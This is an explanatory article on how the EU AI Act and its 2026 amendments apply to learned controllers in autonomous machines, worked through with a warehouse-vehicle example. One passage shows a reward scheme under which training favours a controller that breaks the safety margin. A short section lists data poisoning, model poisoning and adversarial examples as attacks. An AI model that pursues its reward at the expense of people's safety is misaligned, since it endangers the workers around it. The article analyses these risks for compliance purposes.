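# Robustness and explainability under the EU AI Act: technical obligations for learned autonomous systems

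## How EU product law works and what a learned controller is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its technical requirements apply to *high-risk AI systems*, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights because of their use or the product they are part of. Most AI systems are not high-risk. The requirements start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

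A high-risk system has to be robust, meaning that it keeps working properly when something inside or around it goes wrong. It also has to be transparent enough for people to interpret what it does and step in, which engineers usually discuss as explainability. These requirements are not new for machines, but they are harder to meet when a neural network learned the rule the machine follows from data and nobody wrote it.

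### From broad requirement to CE mark

The Act follows the pattern of the EU's older product laws, such as those for toys, lifts and medical devices. Each law states broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Before sale, the maker or an outside body checks the product, and the maker then puts the CE mark on it.

The requirements are broad, as the one on robustness shows. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", according to *Article 15*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The article sets no numerical limits, such as how many centimetres of sensor error a robot must tolerate, and could hardly do so, since the same sentence has to cover surgical robots and programs that sort job applications.

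The detail comes from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act's standards, the process starts with a request that sets out which legal requirements the standards should cover. Experts in the recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) then draft the text. The Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. That citation creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must accept that a product following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and show compliance in some other way, but it must then prove compliance itself, without the help of the presumption.

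Most of the standards for the AI Act are still unfinished, and even finished ones will leave much to judgement. In the 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre doubted that a standard could prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system. They expected standards to set criteria for choosing robustness measures and conditions for testing them. A robot maker will probably still have to choose and justify its own figure for tolerable sensor error.

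The check before sale is called the *conformity assessment*, and Article 43 of the Act sets different procedures for different systems. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the company carries out the assessment itself. Under the procedure reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and examines its design and development process. Other systems need a *notified body*, an independent organisation officially designated to carry out such assessments. Where the AI is part of a product such as a medical device, the AI requirements are checked as part of the assessment that the product's own law already requires.

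After a successful assessment, the company affixes the *CE marking* and may sell the system throughout the EU. The mark goes on the system or, where that is impractical, on the packaging or documents. Springlex's *Article 48 CE marking*, an unofficial copy of the provision, also includes a digital mark for systems supplied as software. Legally, the CE mark is the maker's own statement that the product conforms, though people often mistake it for a government certificate. National authorities can check the statement once the product is on the market.

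### Who has to do what

Nearly all the duties fall on the *provider* and the *deployer*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system. If a firm builds a driverless warehouse vehicle and sells it to a logistics company, the firm is the provider and the logistics company that runs the vehicle is the deployer. A logistics company that builds vehicles for its own warehouses is both provider and deployer.

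The provider also defines the system's *intended purpose*, which is the Act's standard for judging performance. Sales material counts towards this definition, along with the instructions and technical documentation, so broad claims in a brochure can add to what the provider has to demonstrate.

Nine articles matter most for robustness and explanation. The AI Omnibus, which is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It reworded parts of Articles 11, 43 and 72 and left the text of the other six alone. In the Commission's online edition and the Omnibus, they come to this:

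- *Article 9*, risk management: the provider looks for risks throughout the system's life, reduces them, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider writes the file that demonstrates compliance to authorities and notified bodies.
- *Article 12*, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists.
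- *Article 13*, transparency: deployers must be able to interpret the output, and they receive instructions that state the system's limits and tested performance.
- *Article 14*, human oversight: people must be able to monitor the system, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and keep it.
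- *Article 43*, conformity assessment: the provider follows the route for its type of system, and repeats the assessment after a substantial modification.
- Article 72, monitoring after sale: the provider collects and analyses data on the system in use, so that, as the European Commission's *Recital 155* explains, it can correct problems in time.
- *Article 86*, explanation of decisions: a person whom certain high-risk decisions seriously affect can obtain an explanation from the deployer.

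### The learned controller and the warehouse vehicle

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. A thermostat is a simple example. In a classical controller, an engineer writes the rule for choosing actions, often starting from equations for the physics of the machine. A *learned controller* gets its rule from data or trial and error. The rule is usually a neural network, a chain of simple units that each multiply their inputs by some numbers, add another number and pass the result on. These numbers are the network's parameters, and training means adjusting them.

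In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) describe this as a move from explicit mathematical systems, such as differential equations, to implicit ones. They consider it notably harder for engineering than the earlier move from continuous to digital descriptions, because the usual methods of analysis start from equations that a learned system does not provide.

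Consider a warehouse vehicle that slows near people. A sensor measures the distance *d*, in metres, to the nearest person ahead, and a very small network sets the speed *v*, in metres per second:

v = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block of neural networks: ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The vehicle's speed in m/s is ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3), where d is the distance in metres. Up to 1 m, both terms are zero and the vehicle stands still. Between 1 m and 3 m, only the first term is active, so the speed is d − 1. Beyond 3 m, the second term cancels any further rise in the first, and the speed stays at 2 m/s. The network has six parameters: the two numbers that multiply the distance (both 1), the two that are then subtracted (1 and 3), and the two that multiply the units' results in the output (1 and −1).

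The remaining facts about the vehicle are physical. Its distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 m. When it has to stop, 0.2 s pass before the brakes act, and in that time it travels 0.2v. The brakes then slow it by 2 m/s every second, which takes a further v²/(2 × 2), or v²/4. The stopping distance is therefore

s(v) = 0.2v + v²/4

| Measured distance | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
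| 1 m or less | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.16 m |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 0.45 m |
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.86 m |
| 3 m or more | 2 m/s | 1.4 m |

The safety requirement is that the vehicle stops at least 0.5 m from a person. The formula counts only the ground that the vehicle covers, so it treats the person as standing still. (Since the Omnibus, the Act reaches a machine like this through the EU's machinery law and no longer directly.)

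The speed the network sets changes the distance, and the new distance becomes the network's next input. Engineers call this cycle a *closed loop*. At 2.5 m the network sets 1.5 m/s. A tenth of a second later the vehicle is 0.15 m closer, so the network receives 2.35 m and sets 1.35 m/s. With ever smaller time steps and no reaction time, the part of the distance above 1 m shrinks in proportion to e^(−t), where t is time in seconds. Starting from 3 m, the vehicle is 1.74 m from the person after one second and 1.27 m after two. At 3 m it has to slow at 2 m/s², the most its brakes can achieve.

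That last fact follows from the formula for v and the vehicle's motion together, not from the formula alone. Because of the loop, an error also affects the next measurement, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one. If the sensor reads 2.7 m when the true distance is 2.5 m, the vehicle drives at 1.7 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s and takes its next measurement from a place it would not otherwise have reached so soon.

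### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A developer could produce such a network in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, people demonstrate the task. They drive the vehicle around the warehouse while a log records each distance together with the speed the driver chose. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the network's speeds are close to the recorded ones, typically by reducing the average squared difference.

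The network learns the drivers' habits this way, including the bad ones. Careful drivers almost never drive fast 1.2 m from a colleague, so the log contains almost no examples of how to recover when this happens. In the closed loop, a network that copies the drivers slightly wrongly can drift into that situation and may then make a larger mistake because it has so little to learn from.

*Reinforcement learning* uses no demonstrations. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator because early attempts go badly, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training changes the parameters to raise the total reward. Ullrich and colleagues regard reinforcement learning that continues during operation as the AI counterpart of classical feedback control.

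The developer has to choose the reward, which constrains the controller less strictly than a rule would. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 point per metre travelled and loses 100 points each time it comes closer than 0.5 m to a person. In an hour, a cautious controller covers 2,000 m without a violation and scores 2,000. A hasty one covers 2,500 m with two violations and scores 2,300, so training will favour the hasty one. A penalty of 1,000 points would reverse the order, but a controller that violated the limit rarely enough could still score higher than one that never did.

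### The missing specification

Programmers normally write ordinary control software to match a written specification. It might require that speed be zero at distances up to 1 m, rise evenly to 2 m/s at 3 m, and stay at 2 m/s beyond that. A reviewer can then compare the code with the specification and point to the line that is wrong.

A learned controller also comes with documentation of the data, the reward or error measure, and the design of the network. None of it gives the right output for an input that nobody recorded. The data contain answers for a finite number of distances, and the training algorithm determines the outputs for all the others. Suppose the drivers' log ran from 0.5 m to 5 m, and the sensor reports its maximum range, say 30 m, whenever it receives no echo. The network will then command full speed when a measurement fails. The provider may or may not want this, but no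 one decided it. A reviewer cannot check it against a written rule, because the only complete statement of the rule is the network itself.

The half-metre requirement is a partial specification, and an engineer can check the vehicle against it however the network was produced. But it says little about how the vehicle should drive, because a controller that never moves would also satisfy it. Article 9 of the Act requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, so providers must write down at least part of the specification that training did not supply.

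What the provider writes down must also hold for vehicles and sites that differ slightly from those in the data. In a conceptual paper, Ullrich and colleagues warn that the performance of learned systems can fall quickly outside the conditions of the original experiments. They add that some difference is normal in physical machines, if only because of sensor noise, production tolerances or recalibration. Even the first two vehicles off a production line will measure distance slightly differently.

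The warehouse network is unusual in being small enough to read. Real controllers have millions or billions of parameters, and many work from camera images. A single colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, whereas the warehouse vehicle's network receives only one. Nobody can write down which combinations of those three million numbers show a person two metres away. So even a requirement as simple as the half-metre one cannot be stated directly in terms of such a network's inputs.

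## Which autonomous systems the Act covers

Article 6 of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as cars and surgical robots. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex, on road traffic and utilities, is the important entry for autonomous systems.

Neither route applies to systems outside the Act. The Act covers only AI systems, which by its definition infer from their input how to produce an output. This includes a learned controller but not a thermostat that follows a rule written by an engineer. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as an army's reconnaissance drone, even if the drone has a learned controller. It likewise exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. These exclusions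 are unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked.

### Regulated products that need an outside check

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, as some medical software is. Second, that law must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, which involves an outside body.

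Annex I is a closed list of laws on toys, lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices, machinery, vehicles, aircraft and some other products. A robot that none of these laws covers cannot be high-risk by this route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats AI delivered through software updates, add-ons and remote services the same as AI built in at the factory, and includes consumer products as well as professional ones.

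The Commission's draft guidelines are the most detailed reading of Article 6 so far, but they create no obligations of their own, as Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and promised the final version by the end of the year.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess a product entirely by itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. In the draft, the European Commission still treats such a product as needing third-party assessment, because it is subject to extra scrutiny under the product law. On this reading, a toy's AI system is high-risk even if the toy maker follows the standards and so avoids the notified body. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep the option of self-assessment, so "high-risk"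 does not always mean that an outsider has checked the system.

The Omnibus also narrowed the condition. Under the new Article 6(1c), an assessment does not count if the product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. For example, a warehouse vehicle does not become high-risk just because its wireless module needs an outside check of its radio spectrum use.

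### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. Since July 2026, fulfilling a safety function has expressly meant that the provider intends the component to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. The European Parliament and Council added this explanation because they thought the old wording could make more systems high-risk than the risks justified.

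They also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Article 6(1a) excludes a route optimiser that shortens warehouse vehicles' trips by choosing which aisles they use. Its purpose is efficiency, and if it fails, a vehicle takes a longer route or waits in a queue, while a separate system still slows it near people.

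Now suppose the warehouse relies on the same optimiser to keep vehicles out of an aisle while staff restock it, and the vehicles drive at full speed through supposedly empty aisles without checking for people. A wrong route could injure someone, so Article 6(1b) makes the optimiser a safety component, even though its code is the same and its provider still sells it to save time. The European Commission's draft similarly treats software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. It excludes software that only plans when to heat the house, if the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

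A network that detects people and applies the brakes clearly fulfils a safety function, because its purpose is to prevent injury. Marketing it as a comfort feature would not help the provider, because its failure would still endanger people. The Commission treats lane assistance the same way. A car maker may offer it to make driving more pleasant, but a malfunction could steer the car into a collision.

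Most learned controllers that move something heavy near people will probably qualify through the second alternative, however their provider describes them. Under the draft, "failure" includes missed detections, false alarms, gradual drift in performance and late outputs. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss or inconvenience does not count.

Independent safeguards make the classification harder. For example, the warehouse vehicle's speed network might work alongside a conventional laser scanner that cuts the power whenever anything comes too close, even if the network has failed. The Act does not specify whether to judge the network's failure with or without the scanner. In its draft, the Commission assesses danger in the context of the product, and its gas example depends on how the appliance is designed, which suggests that the assessment should include the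 scanner. On that reading, a provider could keep a learned controller out of the high-risk class by adding a reliable safeguard. That would be a sensible incentive, provided that the safeguard works in every case where the network fails.

The definition of a safety component mentions property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. It is also unclear, therefore, whether an optimiser that could damage a rack of goods but not injure anyone qualifies as one.

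### Traffic lights, water and power

The second route is Annex III, which requires neither a regulated product nor an outside assessment. Point 2 of the annex covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure (such as large data centres), road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Commission's draft adds the condition that the deployer must be a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has designated under the EU's directive on the resilience of essential services, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same traffic-light controller could therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another. Deployers do not have to tell a provider whether they have been designated, although they can demand high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. A provider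 that hopes to sell to both cities has little choice but to meet the high-risk requirements.

The examples in the European Commission's online guidance mostly distinguish systems that act from those that only inform. The Commission counts AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as a safety component because it limits possible physical harm on the road. It does not count a platform that analyzes the same traffic but triggers no changes, robots that patrol a heating plant and can only detect problems, or software that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance while separate safety systems keep running.

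The line is much less clear for electricity. McCann FitzGerald list anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown among the high-risk examples. Yet the Commission also gives an example of anomaly detection in grid data, checked by a human operator, that is not high-risk because it "lacks a direct safety function". A provider of such software would struggle to tell which description fits its product. The Commission also treats forecasts of grid imbalances as not high-risk. It accepts that a wrong forecast could affect grid stability, but finds no direct link to harm.

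The word "direct" matters a great deal here, but it appears in neither Article 3(14) nor Article 6(1b), where it is enough that a failure would endanger people. It comes from Recital 55 of the Act, which describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for it to function. That description fits a fire alarm in a data centre but fits a learned traffic-light controller badly, since the lights may not work without it. The Commission's draft nevertheless counts the controller as high-risk. This result is sensible, because a controller that can give green to two crossing streams of traffic is dangerous, but it follows more easily from the new Article 6(1b) than from the recital.

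Article 6(3) also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must document why the exemption applies. McCann FitzGerald expect this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a bridge or a power grid does more than perform a narrow supporting task.

### Section A and Section B

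Whether the Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in a product depends on which section of Annex I lists that product's law. They apply directly to products covered by the eleven laws in Section A, which include those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B contains the laws on cars, tractors, trains, marine equipment, civil aviation (including drones) and, since July 2026, machinery. High-risk AI in these products has to meet the Act's technical requirements only once the Commission has written them into the product's own law.

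Under the amended Article 2(2), this is what applies to Section B products:

- Article 6(1), which determines whether the AI is high-risk.
- Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions, under a plan that the provider agrees with the authority.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws and also contain transitional rules and a duty to review the Act.
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, but only in so far as the product's own law already includes the AI requirements.

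For vehicles and aircraft, the amendments oblige the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. The Omnibus added this clause to seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation. The obligation is fairly weak and has no deadline. The European Parliament and Council expect the vehicle and aviation laws to include matching requirements "in due course". A car could therefore contain a high-risk AI system in late 2028 without having to meet any requirement derived from Articles 9 to 15, although it would still need approval under vehicle law.

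Section A products might not have to meet every requirement of the Act in full. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the law specific to a product already protects people at least as well as a requirement of the Act. It may then limit that requirement for the products concerned, as long as overall protection does not fall.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component. The Omnibus took only machinery out of Section A, so medical devices were still there in July 2026. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B too, as part of a separate reform of the medical-device laws. Adopting that proposal would put surgical robots in the same position as machinery is in now.

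### The dispute over machinery

Machinery used to be the first entry in Section A. Article 6(1) still matters to the maker of a warehouse robot after the move, because the Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, for exactly those machines that Article 6(1) makes high-risk. It must do so through *delegated acts*, which are rules that the Commission adopts itself under a power in an existing law and that Parliament or the Council can block.

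The delegated acts are subject to a much firmer instruction than the one for cars and aircraft. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

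The main argument for the move is that two laws would otherwise regulate the same component. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already covers software, autonomous systems and AI. With a single set of requirements, a manufacturer should not have to assess the safety component under the AI Act and the whole machine separately under machinery law.

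The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) rejects this argument in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), saying that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The Commission's own draft guidelines support this. They list provisions that let manufacturers add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management, and conclude that manufacturers can comply with both laws within a single framework. Even the Omnibus describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, though five recitals later it gives possible overlap as a reason for moving machinery. The remaining arguments for the move are that machinery has its own technical character and that a single law leaves less room for conflicting interpretations. These are real advantages, but smaller than removing a double assessment.

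The unions mainly object that the move leaves a gap in protection. ETUC imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Under the AI Act, the system would have had to keep logs. ETUC fears that workers will have no such guarantee until the delegated act applies, and perhaps a weaker one afterwards.

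The dates weaken the first half of this objection. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would not have applied to it before 2 August 2028, because the Omnibus postponed them for all Annex I products. EUROGIP adds that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime.

If the Commission is late in carrying the AI Act's requirements over into the Machinery Regulation, they will still apply to surgical robots on 2 August 2028, but warehouse robots will have only the general machinery rules. The content of the new machinery rules is also uncertain. In August 2026 ETUC wrote that the Commission had launched a proposal to amend the Regulation, but that nobody yet knew precisely how each requirement would carry over.

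Article 26 requires employers, as deployers, to tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. With machinery in Section B, this duty no longer covers a robot that is high-risk only as a machine, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26. ETUC does not raise this loss for workers. National employment law may contain a similar duty.

Under the Omnibus, until there are harmonised standards on high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. ETUC replies that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. Only one of the AI Act's standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

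### Dates and systems already on sale

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The table assumes that each system contains a safety component and, for the four products, that the product needs third-party assessment.

| System | Route | Where its AI requirements come from | Date |
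|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Article 6(1), Section B | Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | Article 6(1), Section A | AI Act directly, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Car | Article 6(1), Section B | Vehicle law, once the Commission adds them | No deadline |
| Civil drone | Article 6(1), Section B | Aviation law, once the Commission adds them | No deadline |
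| Learned traffic-light controller of a critical entity | Article 6(2), Annex III point 2 | AI Act directly | 2 December 2027 |

Under the grace period in Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The Omnibus explains that a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. A company that lawfully sells one surgical robot in July 2028 may therefore go on selling identical ones in 2035 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

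This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid changing the design. That incentive is awkward for learned controllers, because providers often correct a controller's mistakes by retraining it, and a large enough change would end the exemption. The grace period applies only to the AI Act's requirements, so it does not determine how the future machinery requirements will apply to robot models already on sale.

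Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities get less time. They must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design never changes. This rule will cover many traffic-light controllers, because cities usually run the lights.

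## What Article 15 requires on robustness

The duty to be robust comes from Article 15, whether it reaches a system directly, as with a surgical robot, or through the EU's law on machinery or vehicles. The article has five paragraphs in the European Commission's online edition:

1. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in all three.
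2. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.
3. The provider declares the system's accuracy in the instructions, along with the metrics it used.
4. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This paragraph also deals with backups and feedback loops.
5. Systems must be resilient to outsiders who try to change their behaviour.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites the resilience duty as Article 15(3) and the feedback-loop provision as Article 15(4), but the official text puts both in Article 15(4).

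### An appropriate level

The Act does not define robustness. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level of robustness depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A recital only explains a law, but Article 8(1) makes the same two criteria binding. A robot that cuts tissue therefore needs a higher level than one that carries instruments to the operating table. A provider will also struggle to defend a weakness that its competitors eliminated years ago.

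Before testing whether a system has an appropriate level of robustness, an engineer has to decide what must stay stable and under which changes. Tamponi and colleagues call these the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". Machine-learning researchers usually compare a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on altered data, and treat a smaller drop as greater robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) warns that the same model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another.

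Suppose the warehouse vehicle also has a camera network, and an engineer tests it on 1,000 images, 50 of which show a person. In clear air it finds 49 of the 50 and raises no false alarms. In dust it finds only 40. The share of people it finds drops from 98% to 80%, but the share of images it classifies correctly drops only from 99.9% to 99%, because 950 of the images are empty and it still classifies all of them correctly. Article 15 leaves the choice of metric to the provider, who could truthfully report only the share of images classified correctly. The buyer would learn almost nothing from it about the danger to people.

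Paragraph 1 requires both accuracy and robustness, which may conflict. Nolte and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether making a model more robust necessarily reduces its ordinary accuracy. If it does, the provider also has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Consistent performance over the lifecycle

The Act does not define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance, meaning little spread around the average, could count as consistency. Two vehicles could both detect 99% of people over a year but differ in variance. If one detects 99% every month, its variance is zero. If the other detects 99.8% in each of the six summer months and 98.2% in each of the six darker ones, every month is 0.8 percentage points from the average, so its variance is 0.8², or 0.64.

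An engineer who compared whole years would not see this difference, so someone has to choose the comparison period as well as the permitted variation. Low variance also doesn't show that a system performs well, because a vehicle that fails to detect half of all people every month is still consistent.

The word "lifecycle" raises a smaller problem. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act uses "lifetime" elsewhere, and that "lifecycle" might include design and development. In practice the years of operation matter most, because the Act exempts testing and development before sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 13 also requires the provider to state the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs. For the warehouse vehicle, the provider therefore has to decide how worn the brakes may be before the robustness claim no longer holds.

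### As resilient as possible

Paragraph 4 sounds stricter than paragraph 1. Nolte and colleagues reconcile them by treating "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its specific meaning for robustness.

Read alone, that phrase sets no limit. The warehouse vehicle needs 1.4 m to stop from 2 m/s but 0.45 m from 1 m/s, so halving its top speed would make it more tolerant of late or wrong readings. Halving it again would help further.

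Article 9, on risk management, limits the robustness that Article 15 requires. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must also balance the Act's requirements against each other, and it may leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, so the provider makes it in the first instance.

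It is less clear whether cost counts, because Article 9 mentions technical feasibility but not expense. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* relates the Act to the "reasonably practicable" approach in safety regulation, under which a company can usually refuse a precaution whose cost is far out of proportion to the risk it removes. It argues for adjusting duties to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. That seems the only workable reading, since otherwise a provider could never justify stopping at two sensors when a third would help slightly. But a provider that leaves out a cheap and effective safeguard will struggle to argue that its system is as resilient as possible.

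### Errors in the system and its environment

The errors covered by paragraph 4 may arise "within the system or the environment", especially when the system interacts with people or other systems, so the engineer needs to list them before testing. Article 9 limits the list to known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information.

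For the warehouse vehicle, the list would include the distance error of up to 0.2 m and the missing echo that the sensor reports as 30 m. It would also include conditions outside the vehicle, namely wet floors, which lengthen braking, and workers who step out from behind a rack. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) restates the legal phrase as two questions that apply equally to vehicles: which classes of failure has the provider tested, and how does the running system detect them? *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests checks such as stress testing with extreme loads, detecting changes in the incoming data, and deliberately injecting faults.

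The duty applies to the whole AI system, while most research concerns the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component, including sensors and communication links, and then combine the results. A closed-loop system also needs to be tested as a whole, because a sensor that reads slightly high and a brake that reacts slightly late may each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

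Learned controllers can also fail when nothing is broken, because a network may give a bad answer to an input unlike its training data. Counting this as an error, fault or inconsistency is the much more plausible reading, since a narrower one would exclude perhaps the most typical failure of learned systems. *Recital 75*, as reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports the wider reading because it also mentions limitations of the system and unexpected situations. Nolte and colleagues likewise place distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, under legal robustness. One of their examples is a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images look different.

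### Backups, fail-safe plans and feedback loops

Providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and leaves out every sentence with "may", because such sentences only give permission. The Act therefore does not oblige anyone to install a second sensor. Providers must still take some technical and organisational measures, and the organisational ones could be as simple as a weekly schedule for cleaning the sensor.

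A backup keeps the system working after a fault, while a fail-safe plan brings it to a safe state. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that interrupts operation when it detects an anomaly or when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. The engineer has to set those boundaries and choose a safe state that suits the system, because a warehouse vehicle can usually stop safely but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight.

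The rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a vehicle that once encountered a crowd in an aisle may learn to avoid that aisle. It then collects no more data there, so it cannot detect that the crowd has gone.

This rule does not apply to a controller whose parameters stay fixed, even though every controller in a closed loop affects its own next input. Nolte and colleagues add that feedback loops can also harm fixed models, for example by changing the conditions in which the model operates, and that providers may then have to address these loops under paragraph 1.

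### What the provider has to tell the buyer

Article 15(3) requires providers to declare only accuracy, but Article 13(3)(b)(ii) extends this to robustness and cybersecurity. In the European Commission's text, the instructions must give the levels of all three against which the provider tested and validated the system, the levels the deployer can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them.

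The maker of the warehouse vehicle might write that it tested the vehicle with distance errors of up to 0.2 m, on dry concrete, at up to 2 m/s, and that wet floors lengthen the stopping distance. A logistics company with a wet loading bay would then know that the test results do not cover it, and an authority could check the vehicle against the maker's own figures. Although Article 13's title refers to transparency, the article also helps with robustness, because it adds figures, chosen by the provider, to a duty that specifies none.

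### Accident or attack

Paragraph 5 lists attacks in which someone manipulates the training data (*data poisoning*) or a pre-trained component (*model poisoning*), or designs inputs to make the model err (*adversarial examples*). It also lists confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues would limit the term to flaws that let an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI.

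On one reading, robustness in paragraph 4 covers problems with unintentional causes, and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 covers those with intentional causes. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "robustness" for both, and say "adversarial robustness" when they mean robustness to attacks. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), for instance, describes robustness research as covering attacks, corrupted data and distribution shifts. A paper that reports a "robust" network may therefore contain good evidence for paragraph 5 but none for paragraph 4.

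Nolte and colleagues trace the mixed vocabulary in EU documents to the 2019 ethics guidelines by the Commission's expert group, which included resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act put it under cybersecurity instead, but Recital 27 of the final Act still uses the older wording.

Consider a sticker on a road sign. The sign limits speed to 30 km/h, and the sticker makes a driverless shuttle's network read 80. The camera receives the same image however the sticker got there, but the legal answer depends on its origin:

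- The wind blows an old advertising sticker onto the sign. This is an error in the environment, so paragraph 4 applies.
- Someone calculates a pattern that misleads the network, prints it and sticks it on. This is an adversarial example under paragraph 5.
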